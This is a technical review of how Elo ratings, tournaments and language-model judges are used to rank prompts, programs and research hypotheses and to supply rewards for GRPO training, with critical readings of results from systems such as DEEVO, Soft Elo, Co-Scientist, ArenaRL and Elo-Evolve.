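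*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes combining people's verdicts into a single rating as an implicit voting rule. In an idealised setting, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks candidates exactly as the Borda count does, a voting method that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable candidates over those that a majority loves and a minority hates. A designer may want that, but using Elo builds in this preference without anyone discussing it.

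Some versions of the model give raters different weights. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which the probability that rater u prefers candidate i to candidate j is

1 / (1 + e^−γ_u(s_i − s_j))

where s is a candidate's strength and γ_u is the rater's reliability. This reduces the influence of careless raters. It can also reduce the influence of careful raters with unusual tastes, because the model still assumes that all raters are trying to find the same order.

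Separate ratings for different groups would preserve such differences. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* calculated separate Elo rankings of language models for preferences such as conciseness and humour. GPT-4 came first overall but not for every preference, and some models' positions changed drastically between rankings. An optimiser could keep the best candidates from each ranking, but three groups need three times as many verdicts for the same precision. Separate ratings for each person would be even less practical. REvolve's raters each gave 20 verdicts per generation, or only 2.5 matches per new agent, so ratings based on one person's verdicts would have a standard error of about 220 points.

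## Verdicts from language-model judges in prompt and program search

Replacing REvolve's human raters with a language model lets an optimiser run for many generations unattended. Researchers have tried this mainly with text, such as prompts, programs and research hypotheses. They can test the idea on tasks with known answers by withholding the answers from the optimiser, then using them to check whether the highly rated candidates are better.

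### Debates between prompts

In DEEVO, the system that Nair and colleagues built to evolve prompts, every match is a debate. They ran it for five generations with a population of ten prompts, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role. Each generation has six steps.

1. The program pairs the prompts at random. For each pair, it picks one input from the task, and the model answers it once with each prompt.
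2. Two debaters, each instructed to stay loyal to one of the answers, make opening statements and exchange three rounds of rebuttals.
3. Another call to the model reads the debate and names the better answer.
4. The standard Elo formula updates both ratings, which start at 1000.
5. The model writes one child per pair. It uses the debate to pick out the effective parts of both prompts and takes more from the winner. With a probability of 40%, a further call adds, rewrites, removes or rearranges instructions.
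6. Children fill a fixed quota of places in the next generation. The highest-rated prompts of any age take the rest.

After the last generation, DEEVO returns the prompt with the highest rating.

A match takes 11 model calls: two for the answers, eight for the debate and one for the verdict. A full run has 25 matches, which take 275 calls, and needs about 35 more calls to write and change the children.

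In the first generation, the ratings add nothing to the verdicts. The five winners end above 1000, the five children enter at exactly 1000, and the five losers end below it, so the winners and children take all ten places whatever the quota. A prompt is therefore eliminated after losing one debate about one input. The ratings also can't separate the children, because none of them has played. A prompt that survives all five generations has played only five matches, so its rating has a standard error of about 155 points.

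### DEEVO's test results

The first test, ABCD, uses customer service conversations from a clothing retailer. The second, BBH-Navigate, consists of questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. PromptBreeder is an older evolutionary system that needs a scoring formula. SPO, like DEEVO, improves prompts by comparing outputs, without needing correct answers, but it doesn't use Elo ratings.

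| Method | ABCD, accuracy | BBH-Navigate, F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 68.5% | 91.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 74.5% | 89.7 |
| PromptBreeder | 49.1% | 96.3 |
| SPO | 77.3% | 97.2 |
| DEEVO | 83.7% | 97.0 |
| DEEVO with a single-pass judge | 74.1% | – |

DEEVO's lead of 34.6 points over PromptBreeder on ABCD is weak evidence for Elo, because PromptBreeder did worse there than no optimisation. DEEVO beat SPO, a stronger competitor, by 6.4 points on ABCD and was about level with it on BBH-Navigate.

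The last row shows that DEEVO's lead on ABCD depended on the debates. When a single call to the model decided each match, DEEVO's accuracy fell below SPO's, even though it still used Elo ratings. The debate also guides how the model writes new prompts, so removing it may have weakened both the verdicts and the prompts. Nair and colleagues didn't test debates without Elo, which would have shown what the ratings contribute.

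The DEEVO paper also reports that DEEVO with smaller models beats other prompt optimisers that use stronger ones. On ABCD, DEEVO scored 78.6% with Llama 3 70B, but its 76.5% with Claude 3.5 Haiku was slightly below SPO's score with Sonnet.

Nair and colleagues tested DEEVO on open-ended writing, roleplay and humanities questions from MT-Bench. With Sonnet, DEEVO's answers beat SPO's in 76% to 82% of comparisons and beat those of DEEVO's single-judge version in 82% to 92%. A language model also judged these comparisons, and each category had only five test tasks, so these results are weaker evidence than the accuracy on ABCD.

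In a published example of an ABCD debate, the task has a correct answer, but most of the argument is about whether a structured or a conversational format serves customers better. The rebuttals largely repeat the opening statements.

### Elo ratings and accuracy in DEEVO

Nair and colleagues conclude that Elo can be "a reliable proxy for a ground truth fitness function", given enough generations. In support, they report that accuracy on ABCD has a correlation of 0.137 with the average Elo rating in a generation and 0.156 with the highest. The ratings therefore account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation).

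That correlation is less bad than it sounds. Nair and colleagues used a point-biserial correlation, which relates a number to a variable with two values, presumably whether an individual answer was right. Single answers are hard to predict even from a perfect measure of prompt quality. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 70% to 84% over five generations, and Elo rose exactly in line with it, the correlation between Elo and individual answers would still be only about 0.12.

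A more serious problem is that five generations give only five average and five highest ratings, and both generally rise over the run. Anything else that rises over time, including the generation number, would also correlate with accuracy. Average Elo can also rise through selection alone. The same problem affects the evidence from BBH-Navigate, where the top prompt's F1-score rose with its rating over the five generations.

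An optimiser uses Elo to choose between prompts that exist at the same time. A better test would measure the accuracy of all ten prompts in a generation and check whether the higher-rated ones are more accurate. The correlations don't show whether they are, so DEEVO's final accuracy is better evidence for the whole system than for its ratings.

### Soft Elo

Liu, Wang and colleagues provide a stronger test, because they added a judge and Elo ratings to existing systems that normally use labelled data. Most of their experiments use GEPA, in which a language model rewrites prompts based on how they performed. GEPA keeps a rewritten prompt if it scores higher than the original on a few examples, and chooses which prompts to rewrite by their scores on a labelled validation set. The Elo version is called Soft Elo.

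1. The program chooses a parent by softmax with a temperature of 200, so a 100-point lead makes a prompt 1.65 times as likely to be chosen.
2. GEPA writes a child, which starts at 1600.
3. The judge compares the child's answers with those of its parent and three random members of the pool on the same three examples.
4. Each of the 12 verdicts updates the ratings of both prompts, with K = 32 multiplied by a confidence weight between 0 and 1.
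5. The child enters the pool if it wins at least as many verdicts as its parent.

The confidence weight is the average probability that the agent's model gave to each token of its response in the previous iteration. It measures the agent's confidence in an earlier answer, not the judge's confidence in the verdict, although Liu, Wang and colleagues describe it as reducing the effect of uncertain verdicts. Because the weight is the same for all 12 verdicts, it in effect varies K from one iteration to the next.

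Selection by these ratings is mild. If the opponents are also rated 1600, a child that wins all 12 verdicts with full confidence ends at about 1746. It is then only about twice as likely to become a parent as a prompt still rated 1600. The comparison with the parent is stricter, because a child that loses to its parent never enters the pool.

Liu, Wang and colleagues call Soft Elo completely reward-free during evolution. In their appendix, however, the judge comes after GEPA's own acceptance check, and a child reaches full validation only if its score on the examples improved and the judge accepted it. If the runs followed this order, labelled scores still filtered the children. Validation scores also determined which prompt to report. Without them, the program would have to return its highest-rated prompt, as DEEVO does.

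### Soft Elo against labelled scores

The experiments covered five agent models and four tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions. In HoVer, the model checks claims against several sources, and in PUPA it uses an outside model without revealing private information. In this table, the first number in each cell is GEPA's test score with its usual rewards, and the second is Soft Elo's.

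| Agent model | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 → 59.3 | 78.3 → 86.1 | 50.0 → 60.0 | 62.1 → 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 77.4 → 75.0 | 82.8 → 82.2 | 52.0 → 58.0 | 79.2 → 64.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 → 87.8 | 75.6 → 80.6 | 58.0 → 58.0 | 66.8 → 67.8 |
| Gemma-4 | 75.7 → 73.7 | 88.9 → 93.9 | 48.0 → 58.0 | 71.8 → 72.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.9 → 89.1 | 86.7 → 87.2 | 64.0 → 58.0 | 58.8 → 66.4 |

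Soft Elo wins 12 of the 20 comparisons, ties one and loses seven. If the two methods were equally good, Soft Elo would win at least 12 of the 19 decided comparisons about 18% of the time. The test sets have only 30 to 50 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of 6 to 8 points. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than that.

Liu, Wang and colleagues report a stronger headline result, that their judge-based versions match or beat GEPA in all 20 rows of their table. But each row compares GEPA's single score with the best of six versions. If all seven methods were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of the six would still beat GEPA in six rows out of seven on average, or about 17 of 20.

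Averaging over the 20 settings uses all the data and avoids picking the best version. It also helps separate the effect of Elo from that of the judge, because four of the versions use a judge to accept or reject children but still choose parents by labelled validation scores.

| Version | Extra information for the judge | Choice of parents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | No judge | Validation scores | 71.2 |
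| Judge only | None | Validation scores | 71.4 |
| Soft Elo | None | Elo | 71.8 |
| Elo with K = 64 and no confidence weight | None | Elo | 72.0 |
| Judge with examples | Three examples without scores | Validation scores | 70.0 |
| Judge with scored examples | Three examples with scores | Validation scores | 74.3 |
| Judge with changing instructions | One of three sets of criteria | Validation scores | 74.4 |

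The "judge only" version and Soft Elo give the judge the same information, so comparing them isolates the effect of how parents are chosen fairly well. Their averages are almost equal, which suggests that Elo ratings can replace validation scores for choosing parents without lowering average performance. The confidence weight also made no visible difference, although K changed at the same time.

Giving the judge more guidance seems to have mattered more than the choice of parents. In the last version, a language model reviews recent decisions every ten iterations and sets the judge's focus to the final answer, to both the answer and the reasoning, or to overall quality. This version beat GEPA in 17 of the 20 settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues didn't combine such guidance with Elo ratings.

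### The loss on HotpotQA

Soft Elo had a large loss with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA that the average does not show. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was both the agent and the judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other judges to check whether the gains depended on a model judging its own work, and the results also help explain the loss. GEPA with its usual rewards scored 77.0.

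| Judge | Four versions with validation scores | Elo without confidence weight | Soft Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 to 78.5 | 64.3 | 59.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.6 to 80.5 | 71.6 | 59.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 75.6 to 78.2 | 61.8 | 60.3 |

Soft Elo scored about 60 with every judge, while nearly all versions that chose parents by validation scores stayed close to GEPA. The choice of parents is therefore a more likely cause of Soft Elo's low scores than a poor judge. Choosing parents by validation scores can correct some of the judge's mistakes after it accepts a bad child, whereas Elo ratings come from the same judge and may repeat them. Soft Elo's mild selection pressure may also have spread the run over too many mediocre parents. But neither explains why Soft Elo beat GEPA on HoVer with all three judges.

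On the other tasks, changing the judge made no consistent difference. Soft Elo beat GEPA on three of the four tasks with Haiku as the judge, and on two with either Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4. This is some evidence that its successes didn't come from a model favouring its own answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran Soft Elo with Qwen3-8B at four values of K, using three random seeds for each. The table gives the average score and the range.

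| Task | GEPA, one run | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 63.9 (57.9–74.4) | 62.4 (57.6–68.4) | 64.1 (63.0–65.2) | 59.0 (58.1–59.5) |
| IFBench | 78.3 | 84.8 (82.2–87.2) | 83.4 (80.6–85.6) | 84.3 (83.3–85.6) | 81.8 (79.4–83.9) |
| HoVer | 50.0 | 46.0 (42.0–50.0) | 58.0 (56.0–60.0) | 60.7 (58.0–64.0) | 50.7 (48.0–54.0) |
| PUPA | 62.1 | 54.6 (53.1–57.3) | 59.4 (54.6–64.4) | 62.3 (61.4–62.9) | 57.1 (54.0–61.7) |

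All 12 Soft Elo runs on HotpotQA scored below GEPA, and all 12 on IFBench scored above it. The loss on HotpotQA and the gain on IFBench are therefore unlikely to result from one unusual Soft Elo run, although GEPA had only one run and its score may have been unusually high or low. A single result can be unreliable, since three HotpotQA runs at K = 16 that differed only in their seed were up to 16.5 points apart.

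Liu, Wang and colleagues find no clear trend in K and say that seeds usually matter more. HoVer looks like an exception, because K = 32 and K = 64 both beat K = 16 and K = 128 with every seed. The averages for PUPA follow the same order. A small K may move ratings too slowly during a short run, while a large K may add too much noise, but two tasks aren't enough to confirm this.

A prompt Soft Elo evolved for HoVer with Qwen3-8B had mixed success with other models. Gemma-4 scored 62 with it, 14 points more than with the prompt GEPA had evolved for Gemma-4. But gpt-oss-20b scored 48, 16 points less than with its own GEPA prompt.

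### Keeping the exact evaluator for programs

The experiments with programs don't test Elo ratings. They use the judge to accept or reject each new program and vary only how parents are chosen. The table shows results for two of the four tasks, with Qwen3-8B as both agent and judge. Higher values are better for both tasks.

| What determines the choice of parents | Circle packing, ADRS | Circle packing, ShinkaEvolve | Transaction scheduling, ADRS |
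|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluator, no judge | 1.92 | 1.79 | 3,937 |
| No evaluator, judge only | 1.94 | 1.88 | 3,663 |
| Cheap evaluator on small test cases, plus judge | 2.00 | 2.23 | 3,597 |
| Exact evaluator, plus judge | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3,922 |

ADRS and ShinkaEvolve are the two systems for evolving programs. On circle packing, a low-compute evaluator gave part of the benefit of the exact one. On transaction scheduling, relying on the judge alone reduced performance by 7%, and by 14% with Haiku as the judge. The version with both the judge and the exact evaluator scored best in five of the ten settings, more than any other version. Where an exact evaluator exists, a judge therefore looks more useful as an additional filter than as a replacement.

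### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Research hypotheses usually can't be evaluated exactly, at least until someone does the experiment, so Google's Co-Scientist uses a tournament to decide which ones deserve more work. Gottweis and colleagues give each new hypothesis an Elo rating of 1200. Matches between leading hypotheses are debates with several turns, while lower-ranked hypotheses are compared in a single turn. The system favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones.

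The results affect later hypotheses in two ways. One part of the system combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses but never overwrites them, so each revision is rated separately. Another part summarises common criticisms from the reviews and debates and adds the summary to the instructions for the rest of the system. For example, if reviewers often notice that a proposed drug may not reach the brain, later reviewers' instructions will include a reminder to check this every time.

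Gottweis and colleagues used Elo to compare Co-Scientist with other models on 15 biomedical problems set by seven experts. Co-Scientist's rating eventually overtook those of the other language models and the experts' own best guesses. But these ratings came from Co-Scientist's own tournament, whose feedback had shaped its hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

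Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 of these problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random rankings would average 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 problems, so Co-Scientist's rank is barely distinguishable from chance. Experts also gave it the highest scores for novelty and impact, at 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5. The researchers say that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, but that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

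### Checks against known answers

GPQA diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, allows a more objective check. Gottweis and colleagues use it in their supplement to compare Elo ratings with accuracy, and in their main text to test other parts of the system. One test covers the reviewer that criticises answers and hypotheses. A random right answer had a 64.3% chance of getting a higher review score than a random wrong one, and giving the reviewer a search tool raised this only to 65.1%. Revising the answers raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%.

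A benchmark with fixed answers can test whether a judge recognises correct reasoning, but not whether it recognises a good new idea, because novelty also depends on what others have published. Gottweis and colleagues tested a reviewer's novelty scores on ideas that were already in the literature. The reviewer gave them 6.14 out of 10 when it couldn't search and 2.38 when it could. An optimiser that relies on a judge without search could therefore reward old ideas as new.

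### Laboratory tests of the hypotheses

For a harder test, Gottweis and colleagues tried some of Co-Scientist's proposals on cells in the laboratory. In the main experiments, they looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked proposals and chose five drugs, three of which inhibited the cancer cells.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cancer cells. In one type of leukaemia cell, it worked at an eighteenth of the concentration that affected non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three types were less sensitive to it than the control cells, so the drug would have to be matched carefully to the type of cancer.

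Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five worked better in one type of leukaemia cell than the effects of the separate drugs would predict, and three did in another type. Only two did so in both.

Two other studies, also published in journals in 2025, gave promising results. In one, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked targets for liver fibrosis, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small liver-tissue models. In the other, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species matched a finding that researchers had made but not yet published.

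These results show that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but they are weaker evidence that Elo ratings pick out the best ones. Experts chose which of the leading proposals to test, and no one tested a comparable group of low-rated ones. If low-rated drugs would have worked just as often, the tournament added nothing. The microbiology case comes closest to testing the ranking, because the top-ranked hypothesis was correct, but it is a single case.

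### Judges without ratings

A judge can also guide evolution through a checklist. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that first breaks a request into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. GPT-4o then decides whether a candidate meets each requirement, and the fitness is

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k) / k

where v is 1 for a requirement the candidate meets and 0 for one it doesn't. The better half of a population of four become parents. GPT-4o also explains what is wrong with each candidate, and a smaller model uses this to write the next one. Unlike an Elo rating, the score doesn't depend on the opponents, so scores from different generations are comparable as long as the judge and the checklist stay the same.

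On software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% in the first population to 61.9% after three rounds of evolution. The best competing system reached 39.9%, so the first population already led by about 9 points, and evolution widened the lead to 22. Few projects met every requirement, and their share fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, which is consistent with a drop from two projects to one out of 55.

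Zhao and colleagues also report gains on reasoning tasks and charts, but for these the judge agent that guided the evolution also gave the final scores. They show that the judge is consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90 between repeated ratings at a high temperature, but a judge that always rewards the same flaw would also do well on this test.

An optimiser that keeps only the best candidate so far needs neither ratings nor a checklist. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) compares that candidate with each new one and keeps the winner. Each comparison produces a written explanation, and the language model reads all earlier explanations before writing the next candidate.

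For drawings, the judge is GPT-5-mini, which sees each pair in both orders. A result counts only if the two verdicts agree, and the program tries up to three times before discarding the comparison. Landesberg found an accuracy of 66.3% on close pairs. If each verdict is that accurate and independent of the others, verdicts that agree are right 79% of the time, and about 9% of comparisons end without a winner.

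Lee and colleagues' other experiments use measured results instead of a judge. With accuracy on labelled examples as the measure, Feedback Descent beat GEPA on four of eight model-task combinations and lost on the other four. For drug molecules, they used a score that combines predicted binding strength with drug-likeness. This table gives the average best score over six target proteins, where higher is better.

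| What the language model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Result and explanation | 9.91 |
| Result only | 8.17 |
| No feedback, best of many independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only whether the last molecule was better helped hardly more than making independent attempts, while the explanations added 1.74 points. These explanations contained chemical measurements and comparisons with known drugs, so a language-model judge's comments may help less. An Elo rating records only results, so any explanations must be given to the language model separately, as DEEVO does with the debates when it writes a child prompt.

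## Tournament rewards for training model weights

Verdicts can do more than choose among finished prompts and programs. They can also change the weights of the model that writes the candidates. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response i gets a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A training step makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage.

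When training weights, the candidate is a single response, which the program discards after the training step, so its rating doesn't have to stay comparable over time. A lucky verdict also does less harm because each step averages over many responses, whereas a prompt that wins by luck can stay in the pool for generations. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias in the judge, however.

The gradient used to train model weights depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as their order, whereas a selection rule that keeps the top half of a pool uses only the order. The arbitrary zero and scale of Elo ratings don't matter here, because the advantage formula removes both.

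Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the division turns those differences into full-sized advantages. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge's scores for one response varied about as much between repetitions as its scores for different responses in a group, and they present this as a reason to rank responses instead. But a ranking of eight equal responses still has a first and a last place, so it also produces full-sized advantages. Ranking helps only if the judge orders close pairs more accurately than its scores do.

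Training also takes far more verdicts than people could give. Comparing every pair among eight responses per prompt, with 16 prompts per step, takes about 270,000 verdicts over 600 steps, whereas REvolve used 1,400 in a whole run.

### Three roles for results and ratings

An Elo rating can itself be the reward, as it is for the language model described in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). The reward can also come directly from results, such as a win, a win rate or a final rank, without any rating. Zhang and colleagues use ranks, and Yang and colleagues use points from repeated knockout tournaments. Elo ratings can also be used to choose opponents while something else provides the reward, as in *Elo-Evolve*.

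| Work | Reward for a response | Role of Elo |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | Its Elo rating within the group | Reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Its rank in a knockout tournament | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Its points from repeated knockouts | None |
| *Elo-Evolve* | 1 if it beats an opponent's response, otherwise 0 | Choice of opponent |

### Elo ratings as the reward

*Reward Reasoning Model* uses a language model as the comparator. The model reads two responses, reasons about them and names a winner, with no ties allowed. The paper trains it by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right response and −1 for the wrong one. This approach still needs a large set of preference data, and the only thing it avoids is a network that scores responses separately.

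The researchers then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that came without answers. The model wrote eight responses to each question, the judge compared each response with four randomly chosen opponents, and the resulting Elo ratings became the GRPO rewards.

Drawing opponents at random saves little in such a small group. If each of eight responses draws four different opponents, there are 32 matches but only 28 possible pairs. On average, the matches cover about 23 of those pairs, and about nine matches are repeats.

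During training, accuracy rose steadily on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper reports no control run with win rates as the reward, so the result is stronger evidence for the judge than for the use of Elo. When every pair plays once, replacing win rates with Bradley–Terry ratings changes the spacing of the rewards but not their order.

Ratings have a clearer advantage when the schedule is uneven. In *Reasoning Arena* (2026), the program picks opponents for each response as soon as the model finishes writing it. The program then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results and rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1.

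A competitor that wins every comparison has no finite Elo rating. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) includes an algorithm that repeatedly updates ratings from a group's results, with K = 32, until no update exceeds 0.01 points or it has made 100 passes. A win moves a rating by less than 0.01 points only if the loser is already rated about 1,400 points lower, so the algorithm will usually stop at the 100-pass limit. If the verdicts all agree on one order, the ratings will still be moving apart when it stops. A win rate avoids this problem because it can't exceed 1.

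The full Elo method was only slightly more accurate than a knockout at choosing the best response. With eight answers to each mathematics problem, the judge with 32 billion parameters reached 90.3% accuracy using Elo and 90.0% using a knockout, which takes 7 matches instead of 28. The smaller judge reached 88.5% with Elo and 88.2% with a knockout. Always choosing the most common answer gave 86.8%, and a perfect choice would have given 91.7%.

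### Ranks as the reward

In ArenaRL, the system by Zhang and colleagues, the best of N responses has rank 0 and the worst has rank N − 1. The reward is

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

In a group of eight, the advantages are evenly spaced from +1.53 to −1.53. The judge compares each pair in both orders and considers the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer.

The travel-planning agent's win rate increased with the number of responses in each group. It rose from 16.4% to 20.8% with groups of two, 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of 16. GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%.

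Several differences besides the use of ranks may have contributed to that gap. For the GRPO baseline, the judge scored only the final answers, whereas the final evaluation also covered the reasoning. One of the two evaluating models was also the judge in ArenaRL's training. People agreed with the evaluation in 73.9% of cases, so the judge's peculiarities are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

On a task of writing research reports, much of ArenaRL's improvement came from completing a valid report more often. The agent did so for 32% of the 100 requests before reinforcement learning, 17% after GRPO with scores and 99% after ArenaRL. Among valid reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons with the references and GRPO won 25.2%, though the GRPO figure is based on only 17 reports.

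The gap was smaller on three public writing benchmarks, where ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. Zhang and colleagues also used ArenaRL for a commercial map service and report that its "core business metric", which they don't define, rose from 69% to 80%.

### A small bracket in Tournament-GRPO

Yang and colleagues turn knockout results into rewards by counting wins. In the simplest version of their method, Tournament-GRPO, the program shuffles eight responses into four pairs. A judge picks a winner from each pair, using grading criteria written for that question. Each winner gets one point and goes on to the next round, where the program shuffles the winners again. After the final, the tournament can start again with all eight responses.

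This example has two tournaments among responses A to H.

1. In the first, A, C, E and G beat B, D, F and H. A then beats C, E beats G, and A beats E in the final.
2. In the second, A beats E, B beats G, C beats H and D beats F. A then beats B, C beats D, and C beats A in the final.

The reward rescales the total points so that the best response gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Response | First tournament | Second tournament | Total | Reward | Advantage |
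|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 | +1.90 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | +1.31 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| B, D, G (each) | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.44 |
| F, H (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.02 |

E lost to A twice, once in the final and once in the first round. Repeating the tournament reduces the effect of which opponents a response happens to meet. Each response also gets a separate reward of 1 if it follows the required format. If all eight do, this reward cancels out of the advantages.

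A tournament of eight responses takes 7 verdicts, so two tournaments take 14 and four take 28, as many as comparing every pair once. In the larger version, the judge reads four responses at a time and picks two winners. The program stops when two responses are left, so each tournament takes three calls.

Yang and colleagues don't use their reward curve to judge convergence, and the arithmetic of a single tournament shows why. A tournament always awards 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, so the average reward is 0.29 however good or bad the responses are. In the example with two tournaments, the average is 0.35 because the two tournaments had different winners. With repeated tournaments, a rising curve may therefore only mean that the results have become less consistent.

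### The effect of repeating the tournament

The table shows how Yang and colleagues' report-writing model, with 7 billion parameters, scored on the outside benchmark after the first pass through the data (600 steps) and after the second (1,100 steps).

| Reward | Repeats | 600 steps | 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout in pairs | 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| | 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| | 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
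| | 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| | 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Two winners from each four | 1 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| | 2 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| | 3 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| | 4 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| | 8 | 41.17 | 55.09 |
| Win rate over all pairs | – | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| GDPO, with separate scores | – | 40.61 | 50.71 |

The best tournament score, 55.09, is 4.52 points above the all-pairs result. The abstract reports this as the lead over the strongest baseline, but the strongest baseline is GDPO, which scored slightly higher than all pairs. The lead over GDPO is 4.38 points.

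More repeats did not reliably help. Three repeats of the paired knockout gave the best score after the first pass and the worst of the five after the second. Eight repeats with groups of four went from the worst score in their comparison group to the best. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training, but they ran each setting only once, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the pattern.

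Choosing the best of ten settings also exaggerates the lead. After the second pass, the ten tournament scores average 51.8, about one point above GDPO and all pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Even if the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be nearly 5 points above the mean.

All pairs and four paired knockouts use the same number of verdicts, so comparing them is fairer. They were level after the first pass, but the knockouts led by 4.5 points after the second. A knockout shouldn't produce a more accurate overall ranking from the same number of verdicts, because it distributes them unevenly and treats all first-round losers alike. But it gives the winner a larger advantage, 2.02 in a single tournament compared with 1.53 in a consistent all-pairs ranking. That difference might help training, but we can't tell from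 one run of each.

### Checks with another judge and another task

Qwen2.5-72B both provided the training rewards and scored the benchmark, so Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B, which had taken no part in the training, score some of the models from the first pass. It gave the tournament models 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for GDPO. The tournament models' lead at that stage therefore doesn't come only from fitting Qwen2.5-72B's scoring. The check didn't include the later models, so the score of 55.09 still depends on the judge used in training.

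Scoring the same models three times changed the results by 0.1 points or less, which shows that the evaluation is repeatable. Yang and colleagues call the improvements stable, but repeated scoring doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, four tournament settings scored between 51.1 and 52.5. Their average of 51.6 was almost the same as the 51.7 from comparing all pairs, and about one point above the best method with separate scores.

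Tournaments were also slow. The first 600 steps took 60 to 73 hours with one to four paired knockouts and 89 hours with all pairs, compared with an average of 11.5 hours with separate scores. At that speed, GDPO's second pass would end after about 21 hours with a score of 50.7, while the best tournament setting needed 68 hours to reach 52.3. For a fixed amount of computing time, separate scores may be the better choice.

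### Elo as the scheduler of opponents

*Elo-Evolve* compares each response in a group with another model's response to the same prompt, not with the rest of the group. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes GRPO rewards based on comparisons with another response, but that response is a fixed anchor.

This reward depends on a well-matched opponent, because a group whose responses all win or all lose has no differences to learn from. If each of eight responses has a 50% chance of winning, more than 99% of groups contain both wins and losses. If each has a 91% chance, which corresponds to a 400-point Elo lead, only 53% do.

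The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, starts with a rating of 1350. Its three opponents have ratings that the researchers assigned from the models' size and estimated ability. For each prompt, the program picks opponent k with probability proportional to

e^(−|R − R_k|/T)

where R is the training model's current rating, R_k is the opponent's rating and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the matches on the opponent with the closest rating. The table shows the resulting chances at the start of training.

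| Opponent | Assigned rating | T = 20 | T = 200 | T = 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1400 | 100% | 79% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1700 | 0% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2000 | 0% | 4% | 28% |

As the training model wins, its rating rises and the program moves on to higher-rated opponents. The published algorithm updates only the training model's rating, so the opponents' ratings serve as fixed reference points. Once the training model passes 2000, each opponent's chance of being chosen stops changing, because the rating gap to every opponent grows by the same amount.

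### Results of Elo-Evolve

AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's responses to reference responses. Its length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's preference for longer responses. The table gives the results after 500 steps.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.35 | 33.59 | 7.84 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 49.01 | 37.41 | 7.79 |
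| Only against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20 | 35.84 | 7.99 |
| Only against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18 | 35.55 | 7.89 |
| Only against Qwen3-8B | 46.46 | 34.26 | 7.86 |
| *Elo-Evolve* | 51.18 | 38.03 | 7.82 |

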